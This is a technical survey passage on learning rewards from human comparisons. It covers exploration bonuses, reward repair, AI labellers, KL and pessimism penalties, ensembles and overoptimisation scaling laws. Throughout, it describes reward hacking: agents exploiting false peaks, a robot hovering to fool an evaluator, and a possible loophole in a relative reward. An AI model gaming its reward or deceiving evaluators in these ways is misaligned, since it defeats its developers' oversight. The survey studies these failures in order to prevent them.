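In the corridor, a bonus like this can correct the flat fit. The Gaussian process behind that fit has a standard deviation of 0 at cell 4 and about 0.7 at cell 5. With a weight of 1, the bonus raises cell 5 from 1.30 to 2.01, just above cell 4, so the agent goes there and annotators can compare the two cells. With a weight of 10, the bonus would outweigh the learned reward and send the agent to the far end first.

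RUNE's bonus is tiny by comparison. Its starting weight, β₀, is 0.05, and each network's score lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus cannot exceed about 0.06. Even so, it seems to help on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. These tests added RUNE to PEBBLE, and a program gave error-free labels.

| Task | Comparisons | Success without RUNE | Success with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
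| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep a block into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |

These are averages of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 45 percentage points, so most of the individual differences are inconclusive. It is more persuasive that RUNE did at least as well as the original method in every task and with every label budget. In the door-opening task, its learned reward was also closer to the true reward on states reached by random actions. This suggests that the labels improved the reward model beyond the states its own agent tended to visit.

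An agent may also be unsure where its actions will lead. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, gave the agent several learned models of the environment's dynamics and had it plan by imagining possible futures. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

Σ γᵗ (r + λ_r u_r + λ_d u_d) + γᴴ (q + λ_q u_q),

where the sum runs over the H steps of the plan. Here r is the average learned reward and q is an estimate of the reward still to come after the plan ends. The u terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that later reward, and the λ weights adjust automatically. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Once the budget for labels runs out, it stops exploring in this way and follows an ordinary learned policy.

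UBP2 also uses optimism to choose which clips to label, searching all stored behaviour for pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Across ten Meta-World tasks with simulated labels, its success rate averaged 76.1 per cent over training, against 60.8 per cent for RUNE. Nabail and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
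| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No reward uncertainty in the planner | 75.5% |
| No uncertainty about later reward | 74.3% |
| No uncertainty about dynamics | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of clips | 69.3% |
| None of these four parts | 62.6% |

Giving the agent a bonus for seeking out uncertain rewards made almost no difference here. Reward uncertainty seems to be more useful for deciding which behaviour to show annotators than for deciding where the agent should go. The method in the last row of the table also scored slightly above RUNE, so the planner and the optimistic choice of clips may account for much of UBP2's advantage over RUNE.

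All these bonuses rely on uncertain states being worth seeing. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) suspect that this assumption fails where most states are bad. In a simulated diabetes task, most ways of dosing insulin harm the patient. Labels on many different bad treatments do little to show what a good one looks like, even if the reward models disagree strongly about them.

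### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that rewards written by people often score most behaviour correctly but a small part of it very wrongly. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), therefore keeps the written reward r₀ and learns a correction g, and the agent trains on r₀ + g. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and annotators compare its runs with runs from a *reference policy*, an existing policy that is safe but may be mediocre.

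A comparison that contradicts the written reward can be fitted in two ways: by raising the score of the preferred run or by lowering the score of the other. The ordinary loss does not distinguish between them. PBRR favours lowering, by minimising

comparison loss + λ₁ × A + λ₂ × B.

A is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, where g(τ) is the total correction over run τ. It discourages changes where none are needed. B is the average of g² for the preferred run over wrongly ranked pairs, so it discourages raising that run's score. The weights on both terms shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

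A small example shows why collecting comparisons where the agent goes can be efficient. An agent chooses once among 100 actions. The written reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second, so the agent takes the bad one. The reference policy takes a third action, which is decent. A single comparison shows that the reference action is better than the agent's. PBRR then lowers the bad action's score, and the agent switches to the best action. With pairs chosen at random, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one that included the bad action.

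However, PBRR can stop too early if the second-ranked action is better than the reference but not the best available. The agent switches to that action, annotators confirm that it beats the reference, and the written reward already ranks the two the same way. Nothing then prompts the agent to try a better action that the written reward scores too low.

The full experiments covered pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid of tomato plants. In the grid, the true reward gives points for watering each tomato, while the written reward also gives points for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. In all four tasks, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. In every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round.

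The tomato grid also shows how fresh labels can fail to make an agent explore. PBRR did much worse with the ordinary comparison loss. The reference policy visited only three tomatoes, but annotators usually preferred its runs to those of an agent that headed for the sprinkler, so the reward model learned to give the reference policy's moves high scores. The agent then copied those moves and stopped looking for the other tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues based this explanation on one grid, though the ordinary loss also led to lower and less stable performance in the other tasks.

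A rival method that compared only the agent's own runs got stuck in one half of the grid. Its agent passed a few tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, and annotators preferred the runs that visited more of them. The learned correction therefore made that route more attractive, and the agent never went to the other half. Collecting comparisons where the agent goes doesn't guarantee useful labels, because an agent with a narrow routine produces comparisons that cover little else. PBRR's reference policy helped by giving annotators different behaviour to compare. PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised, so how much the reference differs from the agent may matter more than how well it performs.

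A repaired reward can also stop working as the agent keeps training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents for longer on the finished rewards, performance held up or improved in the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The labels covered only the behavior the agent had reached by the time collection stopped.

### Who supplies all the labels

These methods need a lot of human work, which is easy to overlook when the annotators are simulated. At three seconds each, the 10,000 comparisons in one of RUNE's tests would take a person more than eight hours. In the pandemic task, PBRR used 6,241 comparisons per round, and each would take a person longer than three seconds because it involves two complete 192-step histories of lockdown policy.

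A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, can make some of these comparisons. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew random pairs of single images from the agent's stored experience. They gave the model a one-sentence goal and prompted it to describe how well each image met the goal, then to choose between the two. They discarded pairs for which it gave no preference and trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the rest.

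In every simulated task except folding cloth, six of the seven, agents trained this way matched or beat agents whose labels came from the benchmark's own reward. In sweeping a cube into a hole, the vision-language labels worked better than the benchmark's, perhaps because the benchmark also rewards grasping the cube, which the task does not require. Asking the vision-language model to compare images also worked better than asking it to score each one.

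The learned rewards were noisy. Along a demonstration that steadily completed a task, they dipped many times, and an agent could get stuck at these dips. The labels were also less accurate when the two images showed similar progress. This is a problem when new comparisons come from the states the agent visits, because a policy that settles into one routine produces similar images.

Wang and colleagues also simplified the three robot-arm tasks by making the robot invisible so that the vision-language model would focus on the object. A reward learned from those images cannot penalise a dangerous arm position.

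*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of several labellers on 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly for 70 to 91 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. Several smaller models scored near 50 per cent on many tasks, no better than guessing. Newer models probably do better.

Random labelling errors are tolerable. If a labeller is right 80 per cent of the time regardless of how far apart two states are, a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of about 1.4 between them, which may be too small or too large but has the right sign. Consistent errors are much worse. CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text, picked the image with the more open drawer only 7 per cent of the time. An agent trained on its preferences would probably learn to keep the drawer shut, and more labels would only make the reward model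 more confident in the wrong ranking.

Collecting new comparisons where the agent goes can correct the reward model's mistakes about the labeller's judgement, but not the labeller's own mistakes about the world, because the labeller repeats them on every new state. People can make such mistakes too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between it and the camera, which made the human evaluator think it had succeeded.

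### A reward that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward. When new comparisons are collected during training, each batch changes the reward of states the agent visited long ago, so the agent's estimates of future reward go out of date. Chen and colleagues scored one expert demonstration with the reward model as it stood after 512,000 and 942,000 steps of the same training run, and the scores differed substantially. Some of the difference could be a harmless shift in the reward's arbitrary additive constant, which normalisation would remove.

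RUNE and RL-VLM-F solve part of the problem by recalculating the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. The agent then never learns from a mixture of old and new rewards, though it still has to adapt its behaviour to the new ones.

That adaptation can go badly. In the tomato grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained agents on a reward learned from scratch, and performance rose and fell as labels accumulated. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned to reward being at a tomato, so the agent stood at one tomato indefinitely, even though the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. A developer who cannot see the true reward would not know whether the latest batch of labels had made the agent better or worse. PBRR was more stable in three of the four tasks, probably because its loss discourages unnecessary changes to the written reward.

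Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by rewarding progress. They train a second network, alongside the usual reward model, to compare the current image with one from a few steps earlier. The agent receives +1 if the network is confident that the current image is better, −1 if it is confident that the earlier one is better, and 0 otherwise. The final reward is a weighted average of this relative reward and the usual one. The relative reward, summed over the demonstration, changed much less between the two points in training.

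An agent rewarded for progress can also learn tasks that no ranking of states can describe. If an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, each position is ahead of the one before it, so no position is best. In a test of this task, the agent succeeded with the relative reward but not with the usual one.

Chen and colleagues' method and RL-VLM-F both reached 100 per cent success on six control and manipulation tasks. But in Minecraft, the new method succeeded at milking a cow in 95 per cent of attempts, against 50 per cent for RL-VLM-F, and at fighting a spider in 85 per cent, against 53 per cent. These figures come from three runs and use the best checkpoint of each, so they would not show whether an agent later got worse.

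The relative reward may also create a new loophole. An agent could advance quickly enough to earn +1, then drift back so slowly that the network never predicts with high confidence that the state has got worse. It could repeat this to collect reward indefinitely without finishing the task. This follows from the reward rule, but no experiment has shown an agent doing it.

### Harm during the first visit

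Collecting new comparisons where the agent goes can reveal a false peak in the learned reward only after the agent has reached it. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real robot might injure someone before an annotator sees the images, and a real patient might receive a dangerous dose of insulin. Cheaper or faster labels do not solve this problem, because the agent still has to reach the state first.

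Exploration bonuses can make interaction riskier. UBP2 learns from fewer interactions than competing methods, which helps when each one carries a risk, but it is designed to direct some of them towards states where it cannot predict the outcome. Penalising disagreement, by contrast, keeps the agent away from such states.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy under PBRR stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noise-free labels based on regret and comparisons of every run either policy could produce. It does not cover the agent's behavior in earlier rounds, when the agent may still be exploiting errors in the written reward.

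People can also judge states before the agent visits them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this called ReQueST. It first learns a model of the environment from existing data, which can come from random or otherwise safe behaviour. It then uses the model to construct imaginary sequences of states, chosen for high predicted reward, low predicted reward, strong disagreement among reward models, or little resemblance to anything labelled so far. A person labels these sequences with rewards instead of comparing them, and the agent acts in the real environment only afterwards.

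The search for high predicted reward is the most relevant to false peaks, because it looks through hypothetical behaviour for the same errors an agent would exploit. In tests with simulated users on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, the rewards ReQueST learned transferred to new starting conditions better than those of earlier methods. ReQueST also learned to recognise unsafe states and corrected exploitable errors before the agent acted.

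However, the model of the environment has to extrapolate too. If its data came only from cells 0 to 4 of the corridor, it might never generate cell 9 or might generate it incorrectly. Annotators would then be judging states that do not exist, while the agent could still reach real states they had never seen. ReQueST is therefore most useful where safe data or a good simulator already covers the dangerous places. Elsewhere, annotators still have to watch the agent when it first acts.

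## The case for keeping the agent near the labelled states

An agent can't exploit a false peak in the learned reward if it never visits that peak. A penalty for leaving the labelled region can keep the agent away without anyone having to label the peak or know where it is. Unlike new comparisons, the penalty can work before the agent's first visit, and it needs no annotators once training has begun.

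An agent kept near the labelled states may miss something good. In the 50-step corridor run, a penalty that keeps the agent in cell 4 gives it 46 less true reward than the best policy, but 128 more than following the linear fit. Staying near the labelled states is probably even more worthwhile where a mistake means a broken robot or an overdose of insulin.

### Charging for unusual actions

The most common penalty, the KL penalty, subtracts β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the expected reward. In language-model training, the reference policy π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

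For an agent that produces one output x and stops, there is an exact formula for the best policy. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, gives it as

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward model overrates one image by 3 compared with another. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of producing the overrated image instead of the other by e³, or about 20. With β = 5, it multiplies them by only 1.8. But a real advantage of 3 has exactly the same effect, so a larger β suppresses true improvements along with false ones. And if the reference policy is equally likely to produce both images, the learned reward alone decides between them. A KL penalty therefore protects best against errors on outputs that the reference rarely produces.

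The protection is weaker for a robot because it takes many actions in a row. Suppose the corridor's reference policy starts in cell 4. At each step it stays put with probability 0.98 and tries to move left or right with probability 0.01 each. It reaches cell 9 in fewer than one in 5,000 episodes of 50 steps. With β = 1, an agent that deliberately steps right incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.01), about 4.6, for each step, or 23 for the walk to cell 9. Staying there adds almost no penalty, because the reference policy usually stays put too. Under the linear fit, the walk raises the learned return by 240, so the agent walks to cell 9.

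Raising β doesn't help much here. If the agent chooses how far to walk before it stops, it still goes all the way to cell 9 with β = 10, but with β = 11 it won't step into cell 5, which is a real improvement.

A total divergence of K from the reference policy is enough to make certain any outcome that the reference policy reaches with probability e^(−K). A divergence of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, and e^(−10) is about 1 in 22,000. An agent can therefore stay close to the reference policy at every step and still end up in states the reference policy almost never reaches.

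### Charging for unfamiliar states

The obvious remedy is to penalise states rather than actions. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that learn from videos of successful behaviour. It trains a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of frames from a video, treating the later frame as preferred, so the labels come from the order of the frames rather than from annotators. The model learns a score u(s) for each state s. If the first frame's score is 0, then σ(u(s)) is the predicted probability that s is further along than the start.

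A model trained only on successful videos has no information about other states. Yang and colleagues trained such a model on 20 successful runs through a maze with two walls and mapped its scores. The model gave spuriously high scores to areas that none of the runs had entered, and an agent that always moved towards higher scores would not necessarily have reached the goal. This is direct evidence of false peaks in a reward learned by ranking single states, though the states here are only two-dimensional positions.

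Their agent maximises the average of log σ(u(s)) minus α × KL(d_π ‖ d_e), where d_π is the distribution of states the agent visits and d_e the distribution of states in the videos. Nobody can write these distributions down, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. If D(s) is the classifier's probability that s came from a video and not from the agent, the ratio d_e/d_π is D/(1 − D), and the reward becomes

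r(s) = log σ(u(s)) + α [log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))].

The reward doesn't change in a state with D = 0.5, which the classifier can't assign to either class. In a state with D = 0.01, the reward falls by 4.6α on every step the agent spends there, whereas the corridor agent was penalized for its actions only while it was walking.

The first term also limits how much the agent can gain from a false peak, because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0. If a linear fit gives each corridor cell from 0 to 9 a score equal to its number, the first term is −0.018 in cell 4 and −0.0001 in cell 9. The agent then gains less than 0.02 per step by moving from cell 4 to cell 9, so even a very small α is enough to keep it away.

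Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated Meta-World tasks, with camera images as input. It clearly beat the alternatives, including a version without the classifier, on four tasks, roughly matched the best alternative on two, and did worse than the best on the other two. On a real robot arm, it learned six tasks, the harder ones in under two hours of interaction each. An earlier method whose reward consists only of a classifier learned to reach and push, but failed at the harder tasks and left 60 per cent of the objects on the table in a task that required sweeping them off. A penalty for unfamiliar states therefore works best alongside a reward for making progress.

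However, this penalty doesn't prevent the first visit to a bad state. The classifier learns what unfamiliar states look like from the agent's own experience, so the agent has to visit a state before the classifier can penalise it. In the maze, the classifier at first gave high scores to the whole right half, and learned to single out the states on the successful routes only as training went on. It needs no human labels to learn this, though. Yang and colleagues also warn that it is sensitive to changes in the background, so a moved lamp might lower the robot's reward as much as a real departure from the task.

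### Scoring uncertain states low

A state can be unfamiliar but still have a reward that the labels determine well, and an agent shouldn't have to pay for visiting it. *Pessimism* charges for uncertainty about the reward instead. With an ensemble of reward models, the agent receives

r̄(s) − β × sd(s),

where r̄(s) is their average score, sd(s) is the standard deviation of their scores, and β is now the price of disagreement. Some exploration methods add a bonus for the same disagreement.

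Suppose three reward models fit the corridor's labels but give cell 9 scores of 7, 1 and −2. Their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 3.7, so with β = 1 the cell's pessimistic score is 2 − 3.7 = −1.7. All three models give cell 4 a score of 2, so its pessimistic score is 2, and the agent stays there. But if the three models score cell 9 at 7, 6 and 8, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is only 0.8. The pessimistic score is then about 6.2, and the agent goes to cell 9 even if all three models overestimate it, because the penalty depends only on how much they disagree.

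There are other ways to combine the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, test the lowest score and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both of these, and the plain mean, from a single formula for an agent with a KL penalty of weight β:

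−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average E runs over the possible rewards. The formula approaches the mean when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. Its first two terms, when expanded, are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The table applies each rule to cell 9, with β = 1.

| Rule | Models score 7, 1, −2 | Models score 7, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 7 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1.7 | 6.2 |
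| Mean minus half the variance | −5 | 6.7 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 6 |
| Full formula | −0.95 | 6.7 |

The agent fails in the last column under every rule in the table. In the middle column, the variance rule gives cell 9 a lower score than any of the three models does. The full formula can't do this, so the extra caution comes from keeping only two of its terms.

These rules make sense only if the models' scores have a common zero. Otherwise the lowest score might always come from whichever model happened to have the lowest free constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

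*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever the models in an ensemble disagree or annotators' ratings vary a lot. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds, and almost no safety violations with up to 30 per cent label noise. Such a discount has to handle negative scores carefully, because multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 raises them towards zero and makes the uncertain states look better.

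### What the labels have to cover

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that pessimism can succeed where the ordinary fit fails. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = θ · φ, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With n comparisons, the error of the ordinary fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but only along directions in which the compared items differed. An agent may pick an action whose reward depends on other directions.

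Their example has four actions, with weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9 on the three features.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The result depends on the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. Action a₂ is worse, but the annotator prefers it with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. If that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the agent will usually choose a₁ or a₂, each worth at least 1 less than a₄. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ can't correct this, because the two actions have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

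Their pessimistic method considers every θ that fits the labels reasonably well and scores a policy by the worst of them. For a single action, this amounts to subtracting

f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

from its estimated reward. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, where x is the difference between the two items' features. The factor f shrinks roughly as 1/√n, λ is a small constant, and v is a reference point such as the most common feature vector.

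When n = 10,000 and v = 0, the norm is about 100 for a₁ and a₂, because only one comparison in 10,000 tested the first feature, and about 1 for a₄. As n grows, the norm for a₁ and a₂ grows as fast as f shrinks, so their penalty never goes away, while the penalty on a₄ falls towards zero. The agent therefore learns to avoid a₁ and a₂ and can eventually choose a₄. Nobody compared a₄ with anything, but the comparisons between a₁ and a₂ established what the second feature is worth.

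Success depends on *coverage*, which means that the norm above stays bounded for the average features of the best policy. The comparisons must therefore have tested the directions that matter for that policy's reward, but they don't have to cover every policy the agent might try. If the best policy isn't covered, the agent is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best covered policy. Zhu and colleagues also show that, up to a constant factor, no method can do better in the worst case.

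However, the guarantee depends on the reward model having the right features. Suppose the corridor's reward model uses only the cell number. As comparisons among cells 0 to 4 accumulate, they determine the slope more precisely, the penalty on cell 9 shrinks towards zero, and the pessimistic agent walks there. The theory accounts for uncertainty about the weights but not for the possibility that the true reward isn't a straight line. An ensemble whose members all extend the same line has the same weakness.

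Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not be directly usable with neural networks, and suggest that a KL penalty achieves something similar by keeping the policy within the data. This is reasonable if the compared answers came from the reference policy, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that they generally did not, so a policy can stay near its reference and still be far from the labelled answers.

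### How much optimisation a language model's reward can stand

Most measurements of how distance from the reference policy affects true reward come from language models. They apply only partly to robots, because a language model typically answers a prompt and stops, so a policy close to the reference policy gives similar answers. A robot whose policy is close to the reference policy can still reach very different states after a thousand steps.

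In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

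In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, which is what *overoptimisation* means. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two curves and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4 and fall back to its starting level at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000 and used it to correctly predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimisation.

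These results support keeping the agent close, since it got worse when it moved too far, but they give less support to the KL penalty itself. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also observe that a well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a lot within a small KL budget.

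The same problem occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so a small budget doesn't necessarily make a model follow the annotators' real reasons.

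### What ensembles catch and what they miss

Coste and colleagues tested pessimism in a similar setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and in some experiments they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, reward model ensembles showed no overoptimisation when combined using the lowest score or the variance rule. Using the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

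Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Pessimism reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A KL penalty on its own needed a weight of 0.2 and noticeably reduced performance. This is probably the best evidence for combining pessimism with a KL penalty, since each allows the other to be weaker.

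Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with labels from real annotators. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often scored new answers differently. In summarisation and dialogue, two models with different pretraining gave their top score to different answers out of the same 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more and also had more mistakes in common.

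Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the initial policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for single models. Most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging, because the plain mean usually did as well, or nearly as well, as more cautious rules for combining scores. This disagrees with Coste and colleagues, who needed the cautious rules when labels were noisy.

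Even the varied ensembles missed errors that all their members made:

- In dialogue, the trained policy wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the comparisons were lists.
- In summarisation, the summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text.
- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

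In the summarisation data, the preferred answers were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Every member of the ensemble learned this small preference, and reinforcement learning then pushed length and copying far beyond the range of the data. Much the same happened with joint speed in Tien and colleagues' reaching task. Both are practical cases of the 7, 6 and 8 in the corridor example. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Pessimism depends most on the uncertainty estimate in those places.

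### How far a given number of labels lets an agent go

Gao and colleagues couldn't say exactly how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The theory treats training as a choice among many answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A budget of K limits the gain to σ√(2K). The labels impose a separate limit. Comparisons give no information about an answer that nobody compared, so its expected reward is the average, and any gain has to come from answers that were compared. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and the best of these is expected to be at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)) above the average.

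The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence. A larger budget risks overoptimisation, while a smaller one gives up improvement that the labels could support.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest of their three reward models, √log M explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, while √M explained 80 per cent and M itself 57 per cent. Because log M fitted almost equally well, the square root is less certain than the slow growth. √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold.

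These tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. They also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer can't do. Their theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others. This rules out generalising from labelled to unlabelled cases, which a robot in a continuous world has to do.

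Other recent work questions whether KL divergence from a fixed reference policy is the right thing to penalise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a KL penalty with a penalty on steep gradients during training, and with resets that periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. The KL penalty worked fairly well, but the gradient penalty, used without a KL term, usually did best. Resets were slightly better with the most accurate reward model, where there was less hacking to prevent. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distance in the reward model's internal representation of an answer, and presents this as less restrictive than a KL penalty on individual words. That seems sensible, because two answers can differ in nearly every word and still be equally close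 to the answers the reward model was trained on.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn from a fixed set of comparisons and then continue training online. It reports that keeping a model closer to the labelled data in the first stage can amplify reward hacking in the second when the hacking comes from unfamiliar inputs. Developers generally assume the opposite, that a more conservative first stage makes the second one safer.

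### Good behaviour outside the labelled region

The main objection to all these penalties is that the best behaviour may lie outside the labelled region, as cell 5 does in the corridor. Suppose three reward models score cell 5 at 3, 2 and 1.3. The first continues the line, the second stays level at cell 4's score of 2, and the third falls back towards the average labelled score, as the flat fit does. Their scores average 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so with β = 1 cell 5 gets 1.4 and the agent stays in cell 4. With β = 0.1, the agent would enter cell 5 and still avoid cell 9 if the models scored it at 7, 1 and −2. But a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell that 0.1 is the right value.

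A penalty for straying from the reference policy or the labelled behaviour can stop an agent from getting worse, but it also limits how much the agent can improve. This objection is strongest when that policy or behaviour is poor. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' four tasks, simply keeping the agent close to a reference policy never worked better than repairing the reward with new comparisons.

Coverage gives a partial answer. The features that determine a state's reward have to be familiar, but the state itself can be new. The labels supported action a₄, for example, although nobody had compared it. A robot arm that has learned from many comparisons to keep full cups away from one laptop may reasonably do the same with a laptop on a different table. This doesn't help with cell 5, because no comparison among cells 0 to 4 can show where the true reward stops rising.

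Developers can also move the boundary as they collect labels. If annotators prefer cell 5 to cell 4, developers can move the reference policy to cell 5 and start the penalty from there. When the agent tries cell 6, the annotators will usually prefer cell 5, and the boundary stops moving. Each mistake then takes the agent only one cell too far. But if developers reset the reference policy without collecting new comparisons, the linear fit still scores each cell higher than the last, and the agent reaches cell 9 in small steps.

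## The case for using comparisons to guide exploration only

New comparisons can correct a learned reward, and penalties can keep an agent away from its worst errors, but the agent still maximises a score that is wrong somewhere. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) propose not maximising the score at all. They note that a reward function both defines the best behaviour and guides the agent's search for it. They argue that noisy comparisons from non-experts are good enough to guide the search, even if they are too unreliable to define the best behaviour.

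Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) is a method for tasks in which an agent must reach a particular state, such as three blocks stacked in the right order. The developer specifies this goal state at the start, and the comparisons only help the agent find a way there.

### How the method works

HuGE repeats five steps:

1. Annotators see two states that the agent has visited, together with the goal, and choose the one nearer to the goal.
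2. A network called the *goal selector* learns a score f(s, g) from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. A higher score means that state s is nearer to goal g.
3. The software draws one visited state, the "breadcrumb", with a probability proportional to exp(α f(s, g)).
4. The policy tries to return to the breadcrumb. Once it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, the agent explores by taking random actions.
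5. The policy learns from the stored runs which actions led to which states.

Step 5 relies on *hindsight relabelling*, an idea that Leslie Kaelbling proposed in 1993. Suppose a robot is told to stack a red block but leaves it at the edge of the table. The run is a failed attempt at stacking, but it is also a successful example of moving a block to the edge of the table. The software can therefore treat any state reached later in a run as the goal of the actions that came before it. Training then makes those actions more likely by maximising

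Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ),

where sₜ₊ₕ is the state the agent reached h steps later. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) had already trained policies this way, but without human guidance. Neither the annotators' choices nor the selector's scores appear in the formula.

### What an error in the scores costs

The selector can only choose among states the agent has already reached, so if it scores an unvisited state too highly, that error doesn't draw the agent there. If random exploration does lead the agent to that state, the selector may send it back many times. Once training is over, however, the developer gives the policy the real goal and no longer uses the selector.

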